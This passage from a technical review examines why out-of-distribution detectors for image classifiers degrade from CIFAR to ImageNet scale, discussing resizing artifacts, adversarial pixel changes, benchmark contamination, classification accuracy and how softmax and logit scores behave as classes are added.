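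Much of the VGG networks' gain from larger images seems to come from how the networks shrink an image between layers. A standard VGG network halves the width and height five times, which reduces a 32×32 image to a single point. When Harun and colleagues removed the first two halvings, accuracy on 32×32 images rose from 44.1% to 50.2% for VGGm-11 with augmentation, and from 36.0% to 46.7% for VGGm-17. This closed more than 60% of the gap to the 224-pixel versions. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. CIFAR-100 photographs have only 32×32 pixels of real detail, but enlarging them still raised accuracy for all six augmented networks.

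Harun and colleagues also compared the layers within each network. In networks for small images, the later layers often compress each class into a tight cluster and lose information that other datasets would need. They call this the tunnel effect. Increasing the image size from 32 to 64 pixels did not significantly change the share of transfer accuracy retained in the final features, but increasing it to 128 or 224 pixels raised that share slightly.

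They think the tight clusters are a likely reason why many detectors that work on CIFAR fail on larger images. A detector that relies on familiar images forming compact groups could indeed do well on CIFAR and badly where the groups are looser. But this is a hypothesis, because their experiment tested transfer rather than detection. Larger images could affect the two differently, as the number of classes seems to. When they kept the training set at 10,000 images and raised the number of classes from 10 to 100, the tunnel effect weakened greatly, so features became more useful for new datasets. In Huang and Li's experiments, however, more classes made unknown images much harder to detect.

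### Blur mistaken for detection

A network usually takes images of one size, so experimenters have to resize everything else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) shows that resizing can make results badly misleading. Its detector uses a generative model that takes 64×64 images. CIFAR-10 photographs are 32×32 and have to be enlarged, which blurs them. CelebA photographs, which show celebrity faces, are larger and stay sharp when shrunk. The detector can then tell the two datasets apart by blur, regardless of what the pictures show.

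To remove this clue, they first shrank the larger images to 32×32 and then enlarged both sets to 64×64, so that both had the same blur. These are some of the AUROC figures before and after the correction:

| Known images | Unknown images | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 80.7% |
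| SVHN | CelebA | 100% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Average of all 12 pairs | | 94.2% | 85.0% |

On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, a detector that had seemed nearly perfect performed no better than chance once both datasets were processed the same way. The result for CIFAR-10 against SVHN did not change, because both datasets have 32×32 images and had always been processed the same way.

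The correction removes real detail from the faces along with the misleading sharpness, so the corrected figures apply only to detection on small images. A fair test of large images needs known and unknown photographs that were both originally large. Results on such tests vary widely between generative detectors. *DUO* (2026) gives an AUROC of 59.3% for the method of Heng and colleagues and 99.9% for its own, with 256×256 human faces as the known images and animal faces as the unknown ones.

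Shrinking images can also leave traces. Many CIFAR experiments used shrunken copies of LSUN and ImageNet as out-of-distribution images. *CSI* (2020) reports that a faulty resizing operation left artificial noise in the widely used copies, and that simple data statistics could detect these copies but not properly resized ones. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) tested several leading detectors on CIFAR against shrunken LSUN images, and their performance varied strikingly when only the interpolation method used for shrinking changed.

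Some of the apparent decline from CIFAR to ImageNet may therefore come from inflated results on small images. Resizing can also inflate results on large images. For example, the first version of OpenOOD paired ImageNet-1K with MNIST digits, which are conspicuously blurry at 224×224.

The missing sweep would also have to retrain the classifier at each image size, not just resize the test images. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) measured classification accuracy on artificially corrupted ImageNet images and found that the best test resolution was often the one used in training. A detector might therefore fail at another size simply because the classifier had never been trained on objects at that scale.

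### Deliberate changes to the pixels

In the failures described so far, an unknown image gets a high score by accident. An attacker can also raise an unknown image's score deliberately, by making changes too slight for a person to notice. This seems to be easier when the image has more pixels.

Fort tested it with the 384-pixel network described above and limited every change to 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. He applied the changes to the original 32×32 photograph before enlargement in one condition and to the enlarged 384×384 version in the other. Both conditions used the same network and score.

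| Score | AUROC before changes | Changes at 32×32 | Changes at 384×384 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 93.11% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 90.13% | 71.84% |

The relative Mahalanobis score corrects each class distance by subtracting the distance to the training data as a whole. The Mahalanobis score did worse than random guessing, at 41.33%.

The direction of this result is expected. Any change to the small photograph carries over when it is enlarged, so a person who can edit the large image has all the same options and many more. Each of the 442,368 values can change the score slightly, and these changes add up. The main finding is the size of the gap, but it rests on a small test, since Fort's plots of the resolution comparison include only 32 altered images.

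The results for the 224-pixel version of the network are less consistent. After changes at its full resolution, its AUROC with the Mahalanobis score was 56.14%, better than the 41.33% at 384 pixels. With the relative score it was 69.82%, slightly worse than the 71.84% at 384 pixels. The choice of score can evidently matter as much as the number of pixels. Averaging the scores of two networks raised the 224-pixel Mahalanobis result to 68.67%.

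None of this explains why detectors accept so many ordinary out-of-distribution photographs on ImageNet-1K. Landscapes from Places365 haven't been altered to exploit the network, and Fort's detector did very well on enlarged images before they were adversarially altered.

Later research has rarely varied image size in attacks on OOD detectors. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (2024) studies the related problem of detecting altered images and finds it slightly easier at high resolution. For one common type of alteration, again limited to 1/255, AUROC rose from 99.09% at 224×224 pixels to 99.81% at 512×512, and the share of unaltered images wrongly flagged fell from 8.7% to 2.6%. A larger image gives an attacker more pixels to change, but those changes may also make the alteration easier to detect. An attacker who knew about the detection method and tried to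 evade it would be a harder test.

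## Benchmarks of increasing scale and what confounds them

Most evidence about detection at scale comes from benchmarks in which researchers run the same detectors on several datasets. The datasets differ in many ways besides size, so a detector can do worse on a larger one for reasons unrelated to its size.

Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, made an early comparison of detection methods on large photographs. They trained one ResNet-18 network on 500 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K and another on 217 of the 434 classes in Places-434, a collection of scenes. They tested each network on three kinds of unknown image: random noise, photographs from the other dataset, and photographs of the classes left out of its training.

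The six detectors were MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score, DOC, OpenMax and a one-class support vector machine (SVM). DOC sets a separate threshold for each class. OpenMax uses how unusual an image's distance from the class averages is to estimate the probability that it belongs to no known class. The one-class SVM draws a single boundary around all the training features. The table gives the AUROC for networks with ordinary training.

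| Score | ImageNet network: noise | ImageNet network: Places images | ImageNet network: held-out classes | Places network: noise | Places network: ImageNet images | Places network: held-out classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 97.6% | 82.3% | 78.5% | 75.8% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| DOC | 97.5% | 82.5% | 78.6% | 75.9% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| ODIN | 100% | 90.6% | 85.2% | 88.9% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
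| OpenMax | 85.5% | 79.2% | 74.1% | 99.2% | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| One-class SVM | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.6% | 80.4% | 62.4% | 61.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.6% | 59.2% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 69.3% | 71.4% |

Detection was harder with 217 classes than with 500 in 13 of the 18 comparisons, so the number of classes alone does not determine how hard detection is. With the Places network, MSP had trouble detecting even random noise.

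Roady and colleagues suggest that classification accuracy explains the difference. The ImageNet network classified 78.04% of its known images correctly, and the Places network only 55.06%. Scenes are easy to confuse with one another, so the Places network gives many of its known scenes a low MSP. But accuracy does not explain why the Mahalanobis score did better on Places in all three tests. The reason could be the smaller number of classes or something particular to scenes, and two datasets are too few to tell.

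### From ten classes to a thousand

Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark covers about 40 methods and four sets of known classes. The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC for six of these methods. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy score, and ASH removes most of the feature values and simplifies the rest.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
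|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% / 91.2% | 80.9% / 79.8% | 82.5% / 90.9% | 75.9% / 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% / 89.7% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| KNN | 90.6% / 93.0% | 80.2% / 82.4% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% / 90.4% | 80.8% / 80.4% | 81.9% / 92.3% | 77.4% / 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 78.2% / 80.6% | 82.4% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 95.7% |
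| *Accuracy on known classes* | *95.1%* | *77.3%* | *86.4%* | *76.2%* |

From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of MSP falls by 12 points and that of KNN by almost 20. But all six scores perform better on ImageNet-200 than on CIFAR-100, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, even though ImageNet-200 has twice as many classes and much larger photographs. Both benchmarks use a ResNet-18, but they differ in their unknown images and in the accuracy of the classifier, which is nine points higher on ImageNet-200. Across all four benchmarks, the near-OOD AUROC of MSP rises with classifier accuracy.

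Among methods that use no OOD images in training, the highest near-OOD AUROC in the 2024 paper falls from 92.7% on CIFAR-10 to 82.2% on ImageNet-1K, while the highest far-OOD AUROC barely changes, from 96.7% to 96.1%. Both ImageNet-1K figures come from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image.

Different methods hold these records on different datasets. ASH holds the far-OOD record on ImageNet-1K but is the worst of the six scores in the table on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best everywhere. Performance will therefore often decline from small to large datasets if a researcher uses the same score throughout, but it may barely decline on far-OOD images if they pick the best score for each dataset.

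The comparison between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K is better controlled, because the unknown images are the same. Going from 200 to 1,000 classes lowers near-OOD AUROC by 4 to 10 points for the six scores. Far-OOD AUROC falls by 5 points for MSP and 3 for KNN, hardly changes for Mahalanobis, and rises slightly for ReAct and ASH. But the network also changes, from a ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, whose feature vectors are four times as long. The better network may offset some of the harm from the extra classes, or the longer features may add to it.

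MOS, the method that groups classes, also performed worse than MSP in OpenOOD v1.5. On ImageNet-1K its AUROC was 72.9% for near-OOD and 82.8% for far-OOD images, both about three points below MSP. On ImageNet-200 it trailed MSP by about ten points or more. In Huang and Li's own tests, which used another network and other unknown images, MOS had beaten MSP by almost 11 points. Grouping may still make detection less sensitive to class count, as they found, but it evidently does not guarantee a better detector.

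### Reading a cause into a table

Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about classes and pixels directly from tables of this kind. Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022), in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second network to mark the regions of an image that look unfamiliar, and compared this detector with five others on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They concluded that difficulty generally increases with the number of classes and with resolution. These are their AUROC figures for ResNet classifiers:

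| Score | CIFAR-10 (32×32, 10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (32×32, 100 classes) | Tiny ImageNet (64×64, 200 classes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 90.7% | 79.3% | 72.2% |
| ODIN | 88.3% | 83.3% | 75.3% |
| Energy | 91.7% | 82.1% | 76.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 92.3% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
| ReAct | 91.7% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Heatmaps | 96.5% | 86.7% | 85.3% |

The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is fairly good evidence that adding classes makes detection harder. The image size, network design and six collections of unknown images stay the same, and the detection scores fall on all six. The number of training images per class also drops, from 5,000 to 500, but Huang and Li's experiments suggest that having fewer examples does less harm than adding classes.

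Comparing results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet reveals very little about the effect of resolution, because the number of classes also doubles, a ResNet-50 replaces the ResNet-18, and iNaturalist, SUN and Textures replace the six earlier out-of-distribution test sets. Even so, Mahalanobis and ReAct improve slightly on Tiny ImageNet. If larger images in themselves make detection worse, the effect must be small enough for the other changes to outweigh it.

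The choice of network can affect AUROC more than the move from CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet, which lowered MSP's AUROC by only seven points. Hornauer and Belagiannis also trained a 40-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC with MSP was 65.3%, 14 points below that of the ResNet-18 trained on the same classes and images.

### Known objects in the unknown images

A test set can also make a detector look worse than it is. When the known classes are the thousand in ImageNet-1K, it is hard to collect photographs that contain none of them. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of twelve test sets and looked for objects from ImageNet-1K. They left out unclear cases. These are some of the shares they found:

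| Test set | Images that show a known class |
|---|---:|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| The test set of Galil and colleagues | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Some errors come from overlapping class labels. Places has a "hayfield" class, and ImageNet-1K has a "hay" class. In other images the known object appears by chance, such as a zebra in a picture labelled "striped". A detector that accepts the zebra image as in-distribution is right, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

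This penalises good classifiers most. One photograph shows a flying fox, a bat that is not an ImageNet-1K class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so MSP accepted the image. A weaker ResNet-50 labelled the image a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so MSP rejected it, which counted as a correct detection.

Bitterwolf and colleagues retested a vision transformer after removing the contaminated images. FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score on Species, and by 19.6 and 26.3 points on Places. Contamination had therefore exaggerated the failures and hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

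Huang and Li used the same Places images, so the contamination affects their results directly. With 1,000 known classes, MSP accepted 81.44% of these images. Even if it accepted every image that showed a known object, it must also have accepted about 54% of the truly unknown ones. Contamination therefore makes MSP look worse than it is, but MSP also fails on clean images.

Contamination also increases with the number of known classes, because an image of a hayfield is a faulty test image only if "hay" is a known class. Part of the rise in FPR95 when Huang and Li added classes must therefore be measurement error. However, contamination cannot explain the 42-point rise in FPR95 on iNaturalist, where only 2.5% of the images show a known class.

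Contamination could account for much more of the near-OOD decline in OpenOOD v1.5, where the near-OOD result for ImageNet is the average of SSB-hard and the clean set NINCO. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 80% on truly unknown images and 50% on images with known objects, because it scores those just like ordinary known images. If 41.6% of SSB-hard shows a known class, the detector's AUROC there is about 67.5%. With only 200 of the thousand classes known, perhaps a fifth as many images are contaminated, and its AUROC is about 77.5%. After averaging with NINCO, the difference is five points, even though the detector's real ability is the same. The actual near-OOD declines from ImageNet-200 to ImageNet-1K were between 4 and 10 points.

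This estimate is rough. A known object in the background will often raise the score less than one in the centre, which would make the effect smaller. Comparing the two benchmarks on NINCO alone would avoid the problem. By the same arithmetic, the practical ceiling on near-OOD AUROC for ImageNet-1K is about 90%, so the record of 82.2% is only about 8 points below it.

The hardest tests of Galil and colleagues probably have the same flaw, because classifiers tend to be most confident on supposedly unknown classes whose images show known objects.

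### Results on clean images

To make NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image in 64 classes one by one. They chose classes that would be challenging, so results on NINCO are not simply corrected versions of earlier results. They report FPR95 averaged over the 64 classes:

| Network | Training images | Accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis | Best score for the network |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
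| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K | 80.4% | 72.4% | 85.9% | 62.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet-1K | 77.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% | 61.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet-1K | 84.9% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 53.7% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | ImageNet-1K | 81.1% | 69.5% | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

Twelve of their networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K, and even with the best of eleven detectors for each, they accepted 54% to 64% of the unknown images. Detection with a thousand classes is therefore difficult even when nothing is wrong with the test images. The vision transformer in the bottom row does far better, but it was first trained on a collection with many more classes.

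Cleaner images also changed how the methods ranked. With that vision transformer, ViM, a score that combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the features are, did best on the older test sets, but the Mahalanobis score beat it on NINCO. The relative Mahalanobis score rose from sixth place to second.

### Unknown classes that resemble known ones

Error rates on NINCO vary widely by class. The same vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score had an average FPR95 of 27.5%, but it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution. Classifiers often mistake these for sea lions. It also accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders, which resemble barn spiders, and 84% of doughnuts, which resemble bagels.

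In each of these cases, one known class causes the trouble. If a classifier has no class for sea lions, bagels or anything similar, fur seals and doughnuts should be easier to reject. A longer list of known classes makes such close pairs more common.

The fur seal also shows that a close resemblance does not make detection impossible. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a classifier with "fur seal" among its classes labelled 92% of the same photographs correctly, so the photographs contain enough information to tell the two animals apart. A network whose training did not require the distinction may not have learned it, or the detector may not use it.

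One way to test for similarity is to take the unknown classes from the same collection as the known ones, so that the photographs have a similar style, as Roady and colleagues did. With the ImageNet network, held-out ImageNet classes were harder to detect than scenes from Places for five of the six scores. The opposite was again true for the Mahalanobis score, which reached 68.9% on the held-out classes and 59.2% on the scenes.

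*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) is a cleaner version of this test. The researchers started from ImageNet-21K, which shares its collection process with ImageNet-1K, and removed every class that was a broader or narrower version of a known class. They also removed all living things, because ImageNet's biological categories overlap in confusing ways. They then spent 20 hours choosing among the remaining classes by eye and dropped pairs that people cannot reliably separate, such as violin and viola. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

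They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, and compared the new test set with OpenImage-O, whose images come from outside ImageNet. These are some of the average AUROC figures:

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---:|---:|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% |

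On OpenImage-O, ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH is slightly worse than MSP, and none of the nine detectors beats MSP by even one point. Much of the progress on ImageNet-1K since MSP may therefore come from better recognition of unfamiliar photographic styles rather than unfamiliar objects. This also makes the encouraging far-OOD results in OpenOOD v1.5 less convincing, because detectors can use differences in style there.

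Yang and colleagues illustrate this sensitivity by zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The network still recognised the bird with 98% confidence. ViM and ReAct had ranked the original photograph above more than 99% of the unknown images, but they ranked the zoomed version above only about 61%.

In another test they used networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about any class. A detector on such a network should perform at chance, but several detectors separated blurred photographs from sharp ones. On ImageNet-OOD these detectors stayed near 50%, which suggests that its images do not differ from ImageNet-1K in such superficial ways.

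ImageNet-OOD keeps the number of known classes fixed, so it cannot show how much of the decline from ten to a thousand classes comes from the similarity between unknown images and known classes. To measure that, researchers would have to add known classes while keeping the unknown images equally similar to their nearest known class. Adding random classes, as Huang and Li did, changes both the number of classes and the similarity.

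### Training on examples of the unknown

Similarity between training and test outliers can also inflate results on small datasets. Some methods, of which Outlier Exposure is the best known, train the network to be unsure about a collection of outlier images. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that Outlier Exposure was almost perfect on the usual CIFAR-10 tests but struggled on large ones. They attribute its success on the small tests largely to training outliers that resemble the test outliers. For ImageNet-1K, they found it difficult to assemble outliers that represent everything the network might encounter.

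The results of Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this. On CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure reached a near-OOD AUROC of 88.3%, seven points above the best method that did not use outliers. Its training outliers resembled Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images, which looked quite different from the training outliers, its AUROC was 81.4%, and several methods that did not use outliers did better. Zhang and colleagues did not report a result for Outlier Exposure on ImageNet-1K because they could not easily find training outliers that did not overlap with the test images.

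Roady and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2019. When they trained their ImageNet network with scenes from Places as examples of the unknown, the AUROC of MSP rose from 82.3% to 91.0% on Places images, but by only one point, to 79.5%, on held-out ImageNet classes. If a method of this kind does worse on a large benchmark, it may be because its training outliers resembled the test outliers in the small one.

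### Unknowns that no detector can learn to reject

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) use the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning to study whether detection is possible at all when unknown data resemble known data. Roughly, a task is learnable in this sense if some algorithm, given enough training examples, gets as close as desired to the best possible error rate with high probability. The same algorithm must succeed for every pair of known and unknown distributions in a given family. They derive a necessary condition for learnability and use it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings.

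The simplest obstacle is overlap between the known and unknown distributions. For example, a photograph of a viola may be indistinguishable from one of a violin. Whether the detector should accept such an image depends on how often similar images appear among the unknowns, which it can't learn from a training set that contains only known images. The best decision can therefore be opposite under two possible distributions of unknown images, even when the training data is identical, and any detector must be wrong under one of them, however much training data it has.

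*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that detection is not always learnable, even when the known and unknown distributions never produce the same image. This remains true under a weaker definition of learnability, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the distributions. The paper also gives algorithms for some favourable cases. In one, the known and unknown images do not overlap, and either all the known or all the unknown distributions have smooth densities, so the probability cannot jump between neighbouring images. In another, the known images form a convex region, so any blend of two known images is also a known image. Raw photographs violate convexity, since blending a photograph of a cat with one of a truck does not produce a realistic photograph of either, but a network's features might come closer to satisfying it.

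These theorems support the idea that a detector can fail when unknown classes resemble known ones, whatever score it uses. A longer list of known classes covers more of the space of possible photographs and leaves less room for unknown classes that are clearly separate. But the theorems concern what is possible in principle for whole families of distributions, and they do not predict how much AUROC should fall between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. Fang and colleagues also point out that some conditions behind their negative results may not hold in practice.

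### Classification accuracy

Accuracy on the known classes may be the most obvious alternative explanation to class count, since it usually falls as classes are added. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found a strong correlation between how well a network classifies known classes and how well it detects unknown ones. Galil and colleagues later found a correlation in the same direction for MSP.

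Accuracy affects AUROC in a way that simple arithmetic can describe. Let $a$ be the share of known images that the network classifies correctly. Because AUROC compares random pairs of known and unknown images, it is exactly a weighted average of two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The first term compares unknown images with correctly classified known images, and the second compares them with misclassified ones. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured both parts on ImageNet-1K, over 56 networks and four kinds of unknown image:

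| Score | Against correctly classified images | Against misclassified images |
|---|---:|---:|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% |

GRAM detects unusual correlations among features throughout the network and does equally well in both cases. MSP is much worse at separating unknown images from misclassified ones, because it gives low scores to both.

In OpenOOD v1.5, accuracy is 95% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet-1K. If the two parts stayed at the values in the table, this drop in accuracy would lower the AUROC of MSP by about 4.4 points and that of KNN by about one. The near-OOD AUROC actually fell by 12 points for MSP and almost 20 for KNN. So the larger share of misclassified images may explain about a third of the decline for MSP and hardly any of it for KNN. A less accurate network may also have worse features, which would lower both parts.

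Two comparisons at a fixed number of classes suggest that higher accuracy does not reliably improve detection. Zhang and colleagues tested two transformers with about 81% accuracy on ImageNet-1K and found that they had no clear advantage in detection over a ResNet-50 with 76%. They suspect that most detectors suit convolutional networks better than transformers. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the FPR95 of MSP fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose, but this relation disappeared when they used the best detector for each network. An EfficientNet-B0 with 77.7% accuracy then had an FPR95 of 61.3%, and the transformer DeiT3-B, with 83.8% accuracy, had 61.9%.

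Krumpl and colleagues argue that earlier studies of the relation changed the network design along with the accuracy and tried few detectors besides MSP. They took 56 ResNet-50 networks that shared the same training images and differed only in training method, and ran 21 detectors on each with eight sets of unknown images.

Among networks no more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (about 76%), AUROC rose with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. The correlation was −0.08 among more accurate networks and 0.04 across all networks. Many of the less accurate networks had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberate changes to its input but lowers its accuracy, so the positive correlation among them may partly reflect that training.

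The negative correlation is so weak that higher accuracy hardly matters on average beyond the baseline, but ReAct and a related method, SCALE, declined clearly, while KL matching did not decline at all. Krumpl and colleagues trace the losses to training recipes that blend images or soften labels. These recipes compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logit, so known and unknown images overlap more. ReAct and SCALE rely on the large feature values of a conventionally trained network, and the recipes change those values.

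An analysis of variance suggests that two factors affect AUROC more than accuracy does. The kind of unknown image (near, far, extreme or synthetic) explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The combination of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the network or the detector did alone. Many papers test a new detector on a single standard ResNet-50, so their rankings of detectors may apply only to a ResNet-50 trained that way.

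These results are evidence against the claim that any gain in accuracy improves detection. They are weaker evidence against the idea that falling accuracy causes detection to decline with scale, because all 56 networks had the same thousand classes. Their accuracy varied with the training recipe, whereas accuracy falls from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K because there are more classes and they are harder to tell apart. To separate the effects of accuracy and class count, researchers could hold accuracy fixed while changing the number of classes, for instance by choosing 50 classes so similar that a network confuses them as often as it confuses the full thousand. If MSP did as badly with those 50 classes as with the full thousand, confusion among the classes would be a better explanation than their number.

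## How softmax and logit scores behave as classes are added

MSP, MaxLogit and the energy score are all computed from the same logits, so a few made-up logits can show how each score changes as classes are added. Similar classes do the most harm to MSP. Having many classes also raises the top logit of unknown images by chance, and using logits instead of probabilities does not prevent this.

### Similar classes share the probability

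Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the poor results of maximum softmax probability (MSP) on large datasets to classes that look alike. When a model divides probability between similar classes, such as husky and malamute, an in-distribution photograph gets a low MSP simply because its exact class is hard to determine.

More classes lower MSP even when none of them are alike. Suppose one class has a logit of 8 and all the others have 0. Then

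$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8} + (C-1)},$$

which is 0.997 for 10 classes and 0.749 for 1,000. Each of the extra 990 classes takes a tiny share of the probability, and together they take a quarter of it.

This dilution does not by itself worsen detection. If every image has one raised logit $a$ and zeros elsewhere, MSP is $e^a/(e^a + C - 1)$, which increases with $a$ for any number of classes. With ten classes, an image with $a=8$ scores 0.997 and an image with $a=5$ scores 0.943. With a thousand classes, they score 0.749 and 0.129. AUROC depends only on how the images rank, so it stays the same. FPR95 does too, as long as the threshold is reset for the new classifier.

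Detection starts to degrade when some images lose more probability than others as classes are added. An example is a photograph of a dog compared with an unknown object that resembles one known class. A classifier with ten varied classes has a single dog class, while one with 1,000 classes has five breeds that fit the photograph equally well. All unlisted logits are 0.

| Classes | Image | Raised logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy |
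|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | Dog | one at 10 | 0.9996 | 10 | 10.00 |
| 10 | Unknown object | one at 7.5 | 0.995 | 7.5 | 7.50 |
| 1,000 | Dog | five at 10 | 0.20 | 10 | 11.62 |
| 1,000 | Unknown object | one at 7.5 | 0.64 | 7.5 | 7.94 |

With 1,000 classes, MSP ranks the unknown object far above the dog. MaxLogit and the energy score still rank the two correctly.

The five similar breeds cause this mistake, and the other 995 classes contribute almost nothing. A ten-class classifier with five dog breeds among its classes would also give the dog an MSP of 0.20. Hendrycks and colleagues have some evidence that MSP can fail this way with few classes. They tested networks on PASCAL VOC and COCO, photo datasets with 20 and 80 classes in which one picture often shows several known objects. MSP had an AUROC of 74.2% on PASCAL VOC and 70.7% on COCO, while MaxLogit had 90.9% and 90.3%. The comparison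 is a little unfair to MSP because softmax does not suit these networks, which had learned a separate yes-or-no decision for each class.

### MaxLogit on ImageNet-1K and Places365

Hendrycks and colleagues also compared the two scores on ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers. With ImageNet-1K as the known classes, the average AUROC was 87.2% for MaxLogit and 84.6% for MSP. With the 365 scene classes of Places365, it was 85.8% for MaxLogit and 76.0% for MSP. An earlier version of their paper gives the same comparison for CIFAR-10, where MaxLogit had 90.22% and MSP 90.08%. MaxLogit therefore has almost no advantage with ten classes, as the explanation predicts.

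The averages include several kinds of computer-generated image. The appendix gives the AUROC for each test set:

| Known classes | Unknown images | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet-1K | Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet-1K | Black-or-white noise | 89% | 98% |
| ImageNet-1K | Artificial blobs | 80% | 79% |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 80% | 87% |
| ImageNet-1K | LSUN | 75% | 77% |
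| ImageNet-1K | Places365 | 79% | 83% |
| Places365 | Gaussian noise | 93% | 96% |
| Places365 | Black-or-white noise | 89% | 93% |
| Places365 | Artificial blobs | 72% | 98% |
| Places365 | Textures | 65% | 79% |
| Places365 | Places69 (other scenes) | 61% | 64% |

About half of the ten-point gain on Places365 comes from the blobs. On Places69, whose scenes are the hardest to tell from the known ones, AUROC rose only three points and FPR95 rose from 88% to 89%. With ImageNet-1K as the known classes, the gains on real photographs were two to seven points.

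The two ImageNet-1K averages also seem to cover different test sets. Averaging the appendix results gives 84.6% for MSP only if the blobs are excluded, and about 87% for MaxLogit only if they are included. MSP averages about 84% over all six sets, so the summary slightly understates MaxLogit's gain over MSP.

### The largest of many logits

Adding a "bagel" class to a trained classifier doesn't change its "husky" logit, because the final layer computes each logit from its own weights. In this sense, Hendrycks and colleagues are right that logits "are not affected by the number of classes". But MaxLogit is the largest logit, and the largest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the largest of a few.

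Suppose an unknown image resembles none of the classes, so its logits are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Number of classes | Average of the largest logit | Chance that some logit exceeds 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 74% |

Adding classes raises the top logit much less for a familiar image than for an unknown one, because the familiar image's correct class usually has the top logit already. If that logit is 4, the average gap between it and the unknown image's top logit shrinks from 2.46 with ten classes to 0.76 with a thousand.

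MSP does not avoid this problem either. With a thousand independent logits, the sum in the softmax is almost the same for every unknown image, so MSP ranks those images in nearly the same order as MaxLogit. MaxLogit's advantage comes from how it scores familiar images with several plausible labels.

The real effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. Logits for similar classes rise and fall together, so a thousand classes provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a high logit. The average maximum would also grow slowly, from 3.24 with 1,000 classes to about 4.0 with 21,000. However, an unknown photograph can resemble a known class in ways that random noise does not, and a longer list of classes is more likely to include one it resembles.

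### The energy score adds up the whole list

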